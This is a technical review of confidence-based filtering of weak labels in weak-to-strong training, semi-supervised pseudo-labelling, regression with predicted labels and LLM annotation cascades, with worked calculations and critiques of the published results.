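Burns and colleagues tried the simplest kind of filter in 2023. From each class, they kept the 5% to 20% of examples on which the weak supervisor was most confident, and trained the student only on those. They found the weak labels "typically well-calibrated", yet the filter helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. It stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The pattern was the same for language tasks and chess puzzles. (This filter is separate from the better-known loss in the same paper, which rewards the student's own confidence.)

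Burns and colleagues report the result in one paragraph of an appendix, with no figures for individual tasks. They did not fully tune the method or test what caused the pattern. The filter may leave too few examples, or only easy ones. It may also add little to soft labels, which already contain the supervisor's confidence.

### Too few examples

A rough calculation shows how the number of examples could produce this pattern. Suppose a two-class supervisor's errors fall at random, so that each wrong label cancels a right one in what the student learns. With $n$ labels of accuracy $a$, the net signal is $n(2a-1)$, while random noise grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The labels are then worth about

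$$n(2a-1)^2$$

true labels. The table applies this to 1,000 weak labels, assuming normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.75.

| Accuracy of all labels | Purity of the top 10% | Value of all 1,000, in true labels | Value of the top 100, in true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91% | 40 | 66 |
| 70% | 94% | 160 | 78 |
| 80% | 97% | 360 | 87 |

When the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, the tenth of its labels with the highest confidence is more useful than the whole pool. At 70% accuracy, that tenth is about half as useful as the whole pool, and at 80% about a quarter as useful. The accuracy at which the whole pool becomes more useful matches what Burns and colleagues found, although the calculation ignores what a pretrained student already knows.

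In chess, a small training set can greatly reduce accuracy. Burns and colleagues had 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles for training their student models, so the filter would have left 2,500 to 10,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues later trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on true labels, and it solved 4.0% of test puzzles after 5,000 examples, 28.4% after 10,000 and 36.3% after 50,000. The OpenAI models that Burns and colleagues used had seen chess games in pretraining and probably needed fewer examples, so these figures show only that the explanation is plausible.

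### Only easy examples

Burns and colleagues used true labels to measure how much easy training data hurts accuracy, separately from label errors. They rated each language item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right. They then trained students on the same number of items each time, varying the maximum difficulty. Raising the maximum generally improved test accuracy, although small students got worse again once the items became too hard for them to fit.

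In chess, students trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles (rated 2000 or above) they did about as well as before training or slightly worse.

Training only on easy examples can therefore reduce accuracy even when every label is right. Applying this to confidence filters requires the further inference that they select easy examples. Burns and colleagues compared the weak model's confidence with human difficulty ratings and with GPT-4's judgements of which question was easier. The measures agreed fairly well on mathematics but not much on some language tasks, so the explanation is less convincing for those tasks. Large students also often performed well even when trained only on easy examples.

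### Soft labels already carry the confidence

In the language tasks, the supervisor's confidence reached the student through the soft labels. Let $q$ be the supervisor's confidence in its label and $p$ the student's probability for the same label. With two classes, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p) \;=\; (2q-1)\,(-\ln p) \;+\; (1-q)\bigl[-\ln p-\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

The term with $2q-1$ is the ordinary loss on a hard label, multiplied by a weight that is 0.1 at 55% confidence and 0.9 at 95%. The rest pulls the student's prediction towards 50%. Doubtful labels therefore already count for less, and discarding them gains little if the supervisor is well calibrated.

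This can't be the whole explanation, because the chess experiments used hard labels and the filter showed the same pattern there. The filter also helped in language tasks at 60% accuracy, and it should not have if soft labels already made full use of the confidence. Both points are inferences from the set-up, since Burns and colleagues did not test the filter with hard and soft labels on the same task.

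A filter's effect may also depend on the kind of error it removes. In a simplified test on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with random errors, and the students became much more accurate than the labels. When the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, it hardly improved on the supervisor. A confidence filter removes the errors that the supervisor made with low confidence and leaves the rest. If those low-confidence errors are closer to random, the student might have averaged them out without a filter.

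### Sequence probability, verbalized confidence and a probe

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with supervisors of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and students of up to 14 billion, mostly from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families. For world knowledge, the students learned from weak labels on five multiple-choice datasets (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, SciQ and Social IQa). For mathematics, most students were trained by reinforcement learning on olympiad-level problems and tested on AIME, a school competition. For chess, the students learned to name the best move in a puzzle.

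Each method selected the labels with the highest scores. The scores came from sequence probability (the length-normalised log-probability of the answer), verbalized confidence, or a small neural network probe that Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a neural trust function. The probe takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

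All students in a comparison trained on the same number of labels, so the unfiltered student trained on a random sample of the pool. In world knowledge, the sample size was the number of labels the supervisor got right, capped at 2,000. In chess, it was 50,000. Selecting the labels did not require true labels from the pool, but setting the number of labels did for world knowledge and mathematics, and a real user would not have those true labels.

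The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. The supervisor was Qwen3-0.6B for world knowledge and chess, Qwen3-1.7B for AIME, and Gemma 3 1B for MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Labels chosen by | World knowledge, Qwen3-4B | World knowledge, Qwen3-14B | Chess, Qwen3-4B | Chess, Qwen3-14B | AIME, Qwen3-4B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.5 | 86.0 | 27.0 | 38.1 | 19.6 | 43.0 |
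| Sequence probability | 78.8 | 85.7 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| Verbalized confidence | not tested | not tested | 31.8 | 33.4 | 18.7 | 44.2 |
| Probe | 80.0 | 87.1 | 35.4 | 44.1 | 22.0 | 51.1 |
| Random choice, with true labels | 80.6 | 87.0 | 36.3 | 39.9 | 22.9 | 51.7 |

On world knowledge, sequence probability changed the eight students' accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.4 points compared with random choice. In chess, it raised accuracy for seven of the eight students, by 0.9 to 2.9 points for six of them and by 9.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

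Filtering could add little for the 14-billion-parameter student, because training on random weak labels already brought it within 1.0 point of its score with true labels on world knowledge and within 1.8 points in chess. The 4-billion-parameter student fell 9.3 points short in chess, so cleaner labels could help it more.

Sequence probability failed most clearly in the mathematics test with Llama. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.8% of the test problems before training. After training on 500 of about 7,500 weakly labelled problems, it solved 43.0% when the 500 were chosen at random, 41.3% when they were chosen by sequence probability, and 51.1% when they were chosen by the probe. Verbalized confidence did worse than random choice in eight of the 13 tests that included it, as one might expect given how many of its scores were tied.

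These results are weak evidence against softmax confidence, because sequence probability is a different score. In the multiple-choice tasks, the supervisor's answer was the option whose text it assigned the highest probability, and the filter apparently used that probability without renormalising it over the options. A common phrase can therefore score highly even when it is the wrong answer. Adding five solved examples to the prompt before computing the score made filtering by it better than random selection for all eight students. Part of that gain may come from better labels, if the supervisor also chose its answers with the examples in the prompt.

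### Had the probe seen the questions before?

For the world-knowledge tasks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the probe on MMLU and applied it unchanged to the five other datasets. Its AUROC was almost perfect on three of them and much lower on the other two:

| Dataset | AUROC, Qwen3-0.6B supervisor | AUROC, OLMo2-1B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.997 | 0.998 |
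| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SciQ | 0.851 | 0.781 |
| Social IQa | 0.761 | 0.689 |

A perfect score on OpenBookQA is suspicious because the smaller Qwen3 model answered only 38.6% of the test questions correctly. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained and tested probes within the same dataset, the average AUROC was only 0.82. They attribute the better result with MMLU mainly to its size, about 100,000 labelled questions.

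Overlap between the datasets is a more likely reason. MMLU has only about 16,000 exam questions of its own. The other 99,842 are auxiliary training questions taken from ARC, OpenBookQA and other collections, according to atomgit-ascend's *Dataset Card for MMLU*, a copy of the dataset's description. ncoop57's copy of the auxiliary files, *mmmlu*, has one file each for easy ARC, hard ARC and OpenBookQA, but none for SciQ or Social IQa. The datasets with an AUROC near 1 are therefore the ones in the auxiliary set. The overlap is an inference, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't name the part of MMLU they used, but no other part has close to 100,000 questions.

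If the probe did train on those questions, SciQ and Social IQa are the fairer test. Here is the accuracy in per cent of the trained students, averaged over all eight students and the datasets in each group:

| Labels chosen by | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA | SciQ and Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Sequence probability | 70.7 | 73.8 |
| Sequence probability with five solved examples | 72.5 | 74.6 |
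| Probe | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| Random choice, with true labels | 73.8 | 74.9 |

On SciQ and Social IQa, students trained using the probe still came within about 0.1 points of those trained on true labels. But the probe's lead over sequence probability with five solved examples, which needs only those five true answers, shrank from 1.3 points to 0.2.

The probe needs many more true labels. In a separate chess test, its AUROC was 0.76 after training on 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 after 1,000, 0.89 after 10,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. Someone with 50,000 true chess labels could instead train the student directly on them, and the true-label results for chess measure how well that works. Direct training was slightly better than the probe's selection for the 4-billion-parameter student (36.3% against 35.4%), but the probe's selection was clearly better for the 14-billion-parameter student (44.1% against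 39.9%). The probe is most useful when true labels are plentiful for one dataset and missing for a similar one.

### Why the probe's chess labels worked so well

Weak labels may beat true ones because the probe changes which puzzles the student trains on, as well as how many labels are right. It tends to select puzzles with lower difficulty ratings. To test the effect of difficulty, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew weakly labeled puzzles at random with the same mix of ratings as the probe's selection. In another control, they kept the probe's puzzles and replaced the weak labels with true ones.

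| Training set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Probe's puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Probe's puzzles, true labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, true labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

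Training on easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the label purity in the difficulty control as comparable to that of randomly chosen puzzles. It was probably higher, because a weak supervisor should get more of the easy puzzles right. That would make the larger students' worse results stronger evidence that training on easy puzzles can hurt performance.

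When both sets of puzzles had true labels, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 3.7 points higher after training on the probe's puzzles than on random ones. Difficulty can't explain the gain, since matching the difficulty lowered the student's accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the gradients from the probe's puzzles were more alike than those from other selections, which might make training more efficient. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students, the probe's puzzles with true labels were slightly worse than random ones.

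Some of the labels counted as wrong may also have been good moves. About 4.7% of the labels the probe selected differed from the puzzle's official answer, but the chess program Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move as equal or better. Replacing these labels with the official answers lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The probe for the OLMo2 supervisor had a purity of 93% in validation, but the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached only 41.5% in chess, compared with 54.5% when trained on true labels. A 7% error rate seems too small to explain the 13-point gap by itself. The gap may come from the choice of easy puzzles or from errors that the student readily copied, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran their controls only on Qwen3 models.

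### Weighting preference labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, apply confidence to preference labels, which record which of two replies is better. They trained a small supervisor, OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the rest. The supervisor gives each reply a score, and its confidence in the preferred reply is

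$$C = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected reply. The fraction is the softmax confidence $q$ for a choice between two replies, so $C = 2q - 1$. If the scores differ by 1, $q$ is 0.73 and $C$ is 0.46.

Afzali and colleagues call $C$ well calibrated and point out that it lies between 0 and 1. A score in that range can still be badly calibrated. For example, a constant confidence of 0.99 is much too high for a supervisor with 60% accuracy. If $q$ is calibrated, $C$ can't be, because labels with $C = 0$ would be right half the time instead of never.

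$C$ is nevertheless a sensible weight, because the same factor multiplies the hard-label loss when the student trains on soft labels. In the rough calculation of what weak labels are worth, $C = 2q-1$ is also the best possible weight if $q$ is calibrated. Suppose half of 1,000 labels have 55% confidence and the other half 75%. They are worth about 90 true labels without weights, 125 if the student gets only the more confident half, and 130 with $C$ as the weight. Using $q$ as the weight gives only 107, because 0.55 and 0.75 are too close together. $C$ also did better than $q$ in Afzali and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.7% with $C$ and 69.4% with $q$ on three datasets.

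They tested a filter before they tested weights. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained student's reply to the one it gave before preference training, as a share of prompts. Results are averaged over the same three datasets, which contain replies rated for harmlessness, replies rated for helpfulness, and both combined.

| Training labels | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
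| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| All weak labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Here the unfiltered student trained on the whole pool, so filtering gave better results despite using less data. Weighting did better still, averaging 72.3% over both students against 68.5% for the top 30%. More than half of that advantage came from one case, the Qwen student on the helpfulness data, where the result rose from 58.7% to 70.8%. Weighting also removes the need to choose a cut-off. The best cut-off differed between datasets, and one that was too strict or too loose lowered performance.

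The trend from 100% to 30% is fairly steady in both students, but its cause is less certain. All students trained for five passes over their data, so those with 30% of the labels also took less than a third as many training steps. Fewer steps alone might have helped if the students were overfitting, and the comparison includes no student trained on a random 30% of the labels to check this.

The measure of success also has problems. It uses a reward model instead of human judges, and each result comes from a single run. Before preference training, every student was fine-tuned on the replies that its own labels marked as better. Students with different labels therefore had to beat different starting models, and a poor starting model is easier to beat.

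Higher scores also do not always come with more accurate labels. An earlier labelling method by Tao and Li agreed with human choices on 52% to 53% of the combined dataset, depending on the supervisor, and Afzali and colleagues' method agreed on 63% to 64%. Yet OPT-1.3B scored 66.7% with the less accurate labels and 65.9% with the more accurate ones, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% and 63.2%. These figures come from separate comparisons whose set-ups may differ. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for the combined data also has two results, 64.4% and 71.5%, and only the lower one is below the filter's 67.7%. The claim that a confident weak supervisor beats human labels therefore needs to be tested with repeated runs and human judges.

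### Reverse KL as a weighting without a cut-off

Another way to favour confident labels is to change the loss. Training on soft labels with cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions. With two classes, the slopes of the two losses with respect to the student's logit are

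$$\text{forward: } p-q \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

If the student starts at $p = 0.5$, the forward KL gradient with respect to its logit is 9 times as large for a label with 95% confidence as for one with 55% confidence (0.45 against 0.05). Under reverse KL, it is about 15 times as large (0.74 against 0.05). Every label stays in the training set, but confident ones have more influence early on. This includes confident errors, so reverse KL is risky when the supervisor is overconfident.

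### Filters that discard the hard questions

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what a strict filter removes. Small Llama 3 and DeepSeek chat models supervised students of about 70 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers measured confidence as the share of ten sampled solutions that agreed on the answer. Guo and Yang (2024) also used this kind of signal, which differs from softmax confidence.

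As Shi and colleagues raised the confidence cut-off, label accuracy kept rising, but the students' performance rose and then fell. On the MATH dataset, the average difficulty of the kept problems dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%, so the filter also narrowed the range of topics.

Their remedy is to train the student on the filtered labels and then have it answer the discarded questions. They keep the answers on which its own samples agree, add these to the filtered labels and train a fresh copy of the student on both. The table gives the best results over the cut-offs they tried:

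| Student and test | All weak labels | Filtered | Filtered, plus relabelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek 67B, school mathematics | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the gain came from the filter, and relabelling added another 0.6 to 1.8 points. Llama's results on MATH also improved at both steps, but the published accuracies don't match the published PGRs.

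### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave their unfiltered students different amounts of data, which affects how to interpret a filter's failure. Burns and colleagues, Afzali and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues compared filtering with training on the whole pool, so the benefit of filtering had to outweigh the loss of the discarded labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave both students the same number of labels, which is an easier test for a filter. Filtering by sequence probability failed even that test on world knowledge, which a shortage of examples can't explain. Either the score ranked the labels poorly, or the labels it selected were less useful to the student in other ways.

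| Study and task | Unfiltered student's labels | Share or number kept | Supervisor's accuracy | Change from selecting confident labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language and chess | Whole pool | 5–20% per class | About 60% | Gain |
| Burns and colleagues, language and chess | Whole pool | 5–20% per class | 70–80% and above | No gain |
| Afzali and colleagues, preferences | Whole pool | 30% | 63–69% | +3.3 and +6.1 points on average |
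| Shi and colleagues, school mathematics, Llama | Whole pool | Best cut-off | About 75% | +5.1 points |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, world knowledge | Equal random number | Up to 2,000 per dataset | 43% and 53% | −0.3 to +0.4 points |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess | Equal random number | 50,000 | 7% and 29% | −0.6 to +9.9 points |

Label accuracy explains part of the disagreement. Burns and colleagues' filter helped when labels were 60% accurate, and Afzali and colleagues' preference labels were only slightly more accurate than that. But judging by the PGRs that Shi and colleagues report, their Llama supervisor solved about 75% of the test problems, and their filter still worked.

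The task may explain that exception. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can train the student on several lines of bad reasoning, so removing it could help more than removing a wrong label in a two-class task, which is only one wrong bit. Shi and colleagues also chose the best of several cut-offs, while Burns and colleagues always discarded at least 80% of the pool.

A cleaner comparison would use softmax confidence, renormalised over the classes, on a single pool of weak labels. It would train four students for the same number of steps: one on all the labels as hard labels, one on all of them as soft labels, one on a random subset, and one on the most confident subset of the same size. The gap between the students trained on the two subsets would measure how much ranking by confidence helps, and the gap between the random subset and the whole pool would measure how much performance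 is lost by dropping examples. None of the four studies trained all of these students.

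## Confidence thresholds in pseudo-labelling and in annotation by language models

Confidence filters have been used for longer outside weak-to-strong training. In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a small labelled set, then labels a larger unlabelled set to train itself or a successor. These are called pseudo-labels, and most methods keep only the confident ones. Some annotation systems accept a small model's confident labels and send low-confidence items to a stronger model or a person.

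### FixMatch and the 0.95 cut-off

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) made a fixed cut-off of 0.95 the usual starting point. At each training step, the network classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the network's softmax confidence is at least 0.95, it trains to give the same hard label to a heavily distorted copy. Otherwise the image goes unused at that step, but it can still pass the cut-off at a later one.

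With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch had an average test error of 5.1%, against 41.9% for training on the labelled images alone. On one such set of 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues varied the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Pseudo-labels kept at the end of training | Errors among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.90 | 99.2% | 3.85% | 4.90% |
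| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

They conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. But even the strictest cut-off kept 92% of the labels by the end, so the table gives little evidence about what happens when a filter discards most of them. The differences between 0.90 and 0.99 are also small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the benefit of the 0.95 cut-off must have come from earlier in training. With a cut-off of 0.25, 6.39% of the final labels were wrong. Discarding 1.9% of them, as the 0.95 cut-off did, would have lowered that only to 4.6% even if every discarded label had been wrong. The actual figure was 3.47%, so the network had become a better labeller, presumably because it had trained on cleaner labels. Training on its own labels can also make a network learn its errors and repeat them more confidently. Sohn and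 colleagues call this confirmation bias, a term they take from *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019).

A weak supervisor that labels the pool once has no such loop. Filtering removes some of its errors but doesn't improve its other labels, so FixMatch's results probably overstate what the same filter would do in weak-to-strong training. In FixMatch, the student and the labeller are also the same network, and much of what the student learns comes from the distorted images. When Sohn and colleagues trained it on lightly altered images instead of distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

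### Cut-offs that adapt during training

A fixed cut-off can exclude nearly all the images of a difficult class early in training. FlexMatch (2021) therefore lowers the cut-off for classes with few confident predictions. FreeMatch (2023) moves the cut-off with the network's average confidence and adjusts it for each class. SoftMatch (2023) replaces the cut-off with a weight that falls gradually as confidence drops. Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, list test errors for all of them:

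| Method | CIFAR-10, 4 labels per class | CIFAR-10, 100 labels per class | House numbers, 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 8.27% | 5.02% | 2.08% |
| FlexMatch | 5.14% | 4.96% | 4.95% |
| SoftMatch | 5.13% | 4.91% | 2.09% |
| FreeMatch | 4.90% | 4.91% | 4.14% |

Adaptive rules helped on CIFAR-10 when labels were very scarce, but made almost no difference with 100 labels per class. On images of house numbers, FlexMatch and FreeMatch had about twice the error of FixMatch.

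### Is poor calibration to blame for bad pseudo-labels?

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) argues that pseudo-labelling had performed poorly because badly calibrated networks are confident in many wrong labels. Its method therefore also checks whether the confidence is stable. The network classifies each image ten times with random units switched off, and the method accepts a label only if its confidence is at least 0.7 and the standard deviation over the ten runs is at most 0.05. When the network gives a class a very low probability, the method also uses that to create a negative label, such as "not a truck".

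On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, the two tests together selected more accurate pseudo-labels than confidence alone. The method's final error was 8.2%, compared with 21.1% for the best earlier pseudo-labelling method in the comparison. With 4,000 labels, the errors were 6.4% and 10.9%. The method also retrains the network from scratch in every round, so these gains can't be attributed to the second test alone.

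As evidence about calibration, Rizve and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) within the selected labels fell as they tightened the limit on uncertainty. Almost any filter that removes errors would have this effect, because an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. The second test leaves the confidence values unchanged and separates labels with the same confidence by how stable they are, so it improves selection by ranking the labels better. Rizve and colleagues also divide the logits by a temperature of 2, but with a fixed cut-off this has much the same effect as choosing a stricter cut-off.

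### When almost every label passes

A confidence cut-off of 0.95 can remove half the labels from one supervisor and almost none from another. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) shows this for image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. A teacher built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, had a confidence of at least 0.95 on 98% of pixels in the Pascal VOC photographs, compared with 53% for a teacher built on the older ResNet-50. The ResNet teacher was only partly trained, so the difference is not due to architecture alone.

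This crowding at the top of the scale is called saturation, and a saturated teacher can still be well calibrated. The DINOv2 teacher had an ECE of 0.007, because nearly all of its confident labels were right. The cut-off raised the share of correct labels only from about 97.7% to 98.5%, because it removed so few pixels. Those few included 37% of the teacher's errors, and together these figures imply that roughly two in five rejected pixels were wrong.

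Adaptive cut-offs did worse with this teacher. One rule from Tarubinga's earlier work can't set the cut-off above 0.34, and it let through 99.9% of the errors. Tarubinga trained students three times with each of six rules and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The fixed cut-off averaged 86.2%, and the adaptive rules ranged from 79.4% for FreeMatch to 84.4%. The gap to the best adaptive rule could be due to chance, since one of the three fixed-cut-off runs reached only 84.1%. The fixed rule also used a different training loss.

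On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, the DINOv2 teachers were again confident on more than 80% of pixels, but only 89% of those labels were right. An adaptive rule beat the fixed cut-off by 1.5 points with one teacher and 0.7 with another, in single runs. Tarubinga therefore proposes using held-out labels to measure purity, the share of labels above the cut-off that are correct, and keeping the fixed cut-off if purity is at least 95% but switching to the adaptive rule if it is lower. This picked the better rule for all six teachers tested. But purity was about 98% for four of them and 89% for the other two, so any boundary between those values would have led to the same choices.

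The explanation for the ADE20K result is weak. Tarubinga suggests that the adaptive rule reduces the harm from confident errors by weighting each pixel by its confidence. But a wrong label with a confidence of 0.97 still gets 97% of the full weight.

The advice to measure purity on held-out data is well supported. On ADE20K, the confident labels appeared to be 98.4% right on images used in training and 89.3% right on others. A cut-off that worked for one supervisor therefore needs a new check before it is used with another. Keeping a fixed share of the most confident labels avoids saturation, because softmax scores of 0.97 and 0.9999 can still be ranked.

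### The spread of the remaining probabilities

Two predictions with 90% confidence can divide the other 10% differently. Liu and colleagues prefer predictions that spread it evenly, because a single strong rival may mean that the network is confusing two classes. Their score, where lower is better, is

$$-\ln p + \frac{(K-1)^2}{2(1-p)}\,v$$

Here $p$ is the confidence, $K$ the number of classes and $v$ the variance of the other $K-1$ probabilities. With ten classes and 90% confidence, the score is 0.105 if the other nine classes share the remaining 10% equally. If a single other class has all of that 10%, the score is 0.505, the same as for a prediction with 60% confidence and the rest spread evenly. The method uses the two terms to split each batch into a more reliable and a less reliable group, then weights each label.

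Liu and colleagues derive the score by comparing each prediction with an ideal one that spreads the leftover probability evenly, so the derivation assumes a preference for evenly spread predictions and doesn't establish that they are more often right. Their segmentation experiment is better evidence. On Pascal VOC, a fixed cut-off of 0.95 gave an overlap of 77.2%. Removing the confident labels that the new rule rejected raised it to 78.9%, and adding the less confident labels that it accepted raised it to 79.8%.

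The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the baseline. With 100 labels per class, the new method had an error of 4.75%. A 0.95 cut-off gave an error of 8.75% in the same training set-up and 5.02% in FixMatch.

With two classes, $v$ is always zero, so this score too ranks labels exactly as softmax confidence does.

### Thresholded labels in a regression

Researchers also use predicted labels to estimate quantities, and a threshold can bias these estimates even if most labels are right. Suppose sarcastic reviews are on average 10 words longer than sincere ones. If 90% of the reviews a classifier labels "sarcastic" are sarcastic, and 20% of those it labels "sincere" are also sarcastic, the measured difference is only 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 7 words, assuming the errors are unrelated to length.

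Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives this shrinkage for regressions with control variables. The estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by

$$\kappa = \frac{E[a_{\text{hard}}\, a_{\text{soft}}]}{E[a_{\text{hard}}^2]}$$

where $a_{\text{soft}}$ is the part of the classifier's probability that the controls can't predict, and $a_{\text{hard}}$ is the same for the thresholded label. Without controls, $\kappa$ is the difference in average probability between the two labelled groups, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the example if the classifier is calibrated. One can therefore compute the bias without true labels.

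The result depends on strong assumptions. The effect must be the same for everyone, and the probabilities must be calibrated at every value of the controls, not just on average. The classifier's score must contain information that the controls lack, and it must be related to the outcome only through the group and the controls.

In simulations that met these assumptions, the true effect was 1. Hard labels gave an average estimate of 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.15 at a threshold of 0.9, close to the predicted 0.25 and 0.17. An estimator that uses the probabilities directly gave average estimates between 0.98 and 1.01.

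The formula was much less accurate for a filter that discards doubtful items, which is the case closest to weak-to-strong training. At a cut-off of 0.90, the predicted bias was 0.32 and the measured bias was 1.7. Kurbucz attributes such gaps to the high variance of estimates from few items, but chance can't explain a gap this large over 400 repetitions.

The diagnostic has three steps:

1. Predict the classifier's probabilities from the controls and measure the variance left over. If it is close to zero, the probabilities can't identify the effect.
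2. Compute $\kappa$ at each candidate threshold.
3. Use only the true labels if they give a smaller standard error than the probabilities do. Otherwise use the probabilities if $\kappa$ is far from 1 at every threshold, and either method if it is not.

Kurbucz's result on the one real dataset is a reason not to use probabilities by default. The task was to estimate how many more years of education high earners have than other people when only some incomes are known. The target was 2.02 years. With 2,000 true labels, the thresholded labels underestimated it by 0.16 years on average, while the probabilities overestimated it by 1.19. Using the true labels alone gave the smallest error.

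Kurbucz blames the difficulty of estimating the roles of the controls. A violated assumption seems a more likely cause, because the classifier used occupation, which is related to education even among people with the same income. The bias of the probabilities also grew as the number of true labels rose from 500 to 2,000, which fits a violated assumption better than a shortage of data. A diagnostic based on standard errors and $\kappa$ can't detect this problem.

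Shrinkage affects a student classifier less than it affects a regression. In the sarcasm example, most items in each labelled group still have the correct label, so a student can learn the correct decision even though its probabilities will be too moderate.

### Sending doubtful items to a better annotator

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply a confidence filter to language models that judge which of two replies people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. To measure its confidence, they show it examples of different annotators' choices and check how consistent its verdicts are. If its confidence is below a cut-off, a stronger model judges the pair, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. They set the cut-offs on human-labelled data to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people.

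On a subset of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the system judged almost 80% of the pairs and agreed with people on over 80% of those, even with models as small as Mistral-7B. GPT-4, which judged every pair, almost never reached 80% agreement. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because it could skip the hardest fifth of the pairs.

A cascade of language models can save a lot of money when the cheap model handles most items. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) report in *FrugalGPT* that a cascade matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. The cascade used a small trained scorer to decide when to accept an answer.

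Suppose a small model labels 1,000 items at a cost of 1 unit each, and 800 of the labels pass the filter, of which 90% are correct. A large model then labels the other 200 items at 20 units each. The total cost is 5,000 units, compared with 20,000 for using the large model throughout. If the large model is right on 90% of the whole pool but only 75% of those 200 items, 87% of the final labels are correct. Assuming 90% accuracy on those items too would overestimate the final accuracy by 3 percentage points.

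A cascade keeps the doubtful items in the dataset and usually gives them better labels, so its filter can be strict without leaving mostly easy examples. Weak-to-strong training has no stronger labeller, so its filter usually discards these items. The closest equivalent to a cascade is Shi and colleagues' method, in which the partly trained student answers the questions that the filter removed. If people can reliably label even a few hundred items, they could include some of the doubtful ones, as long as a separate random sample remains for measuring purity.
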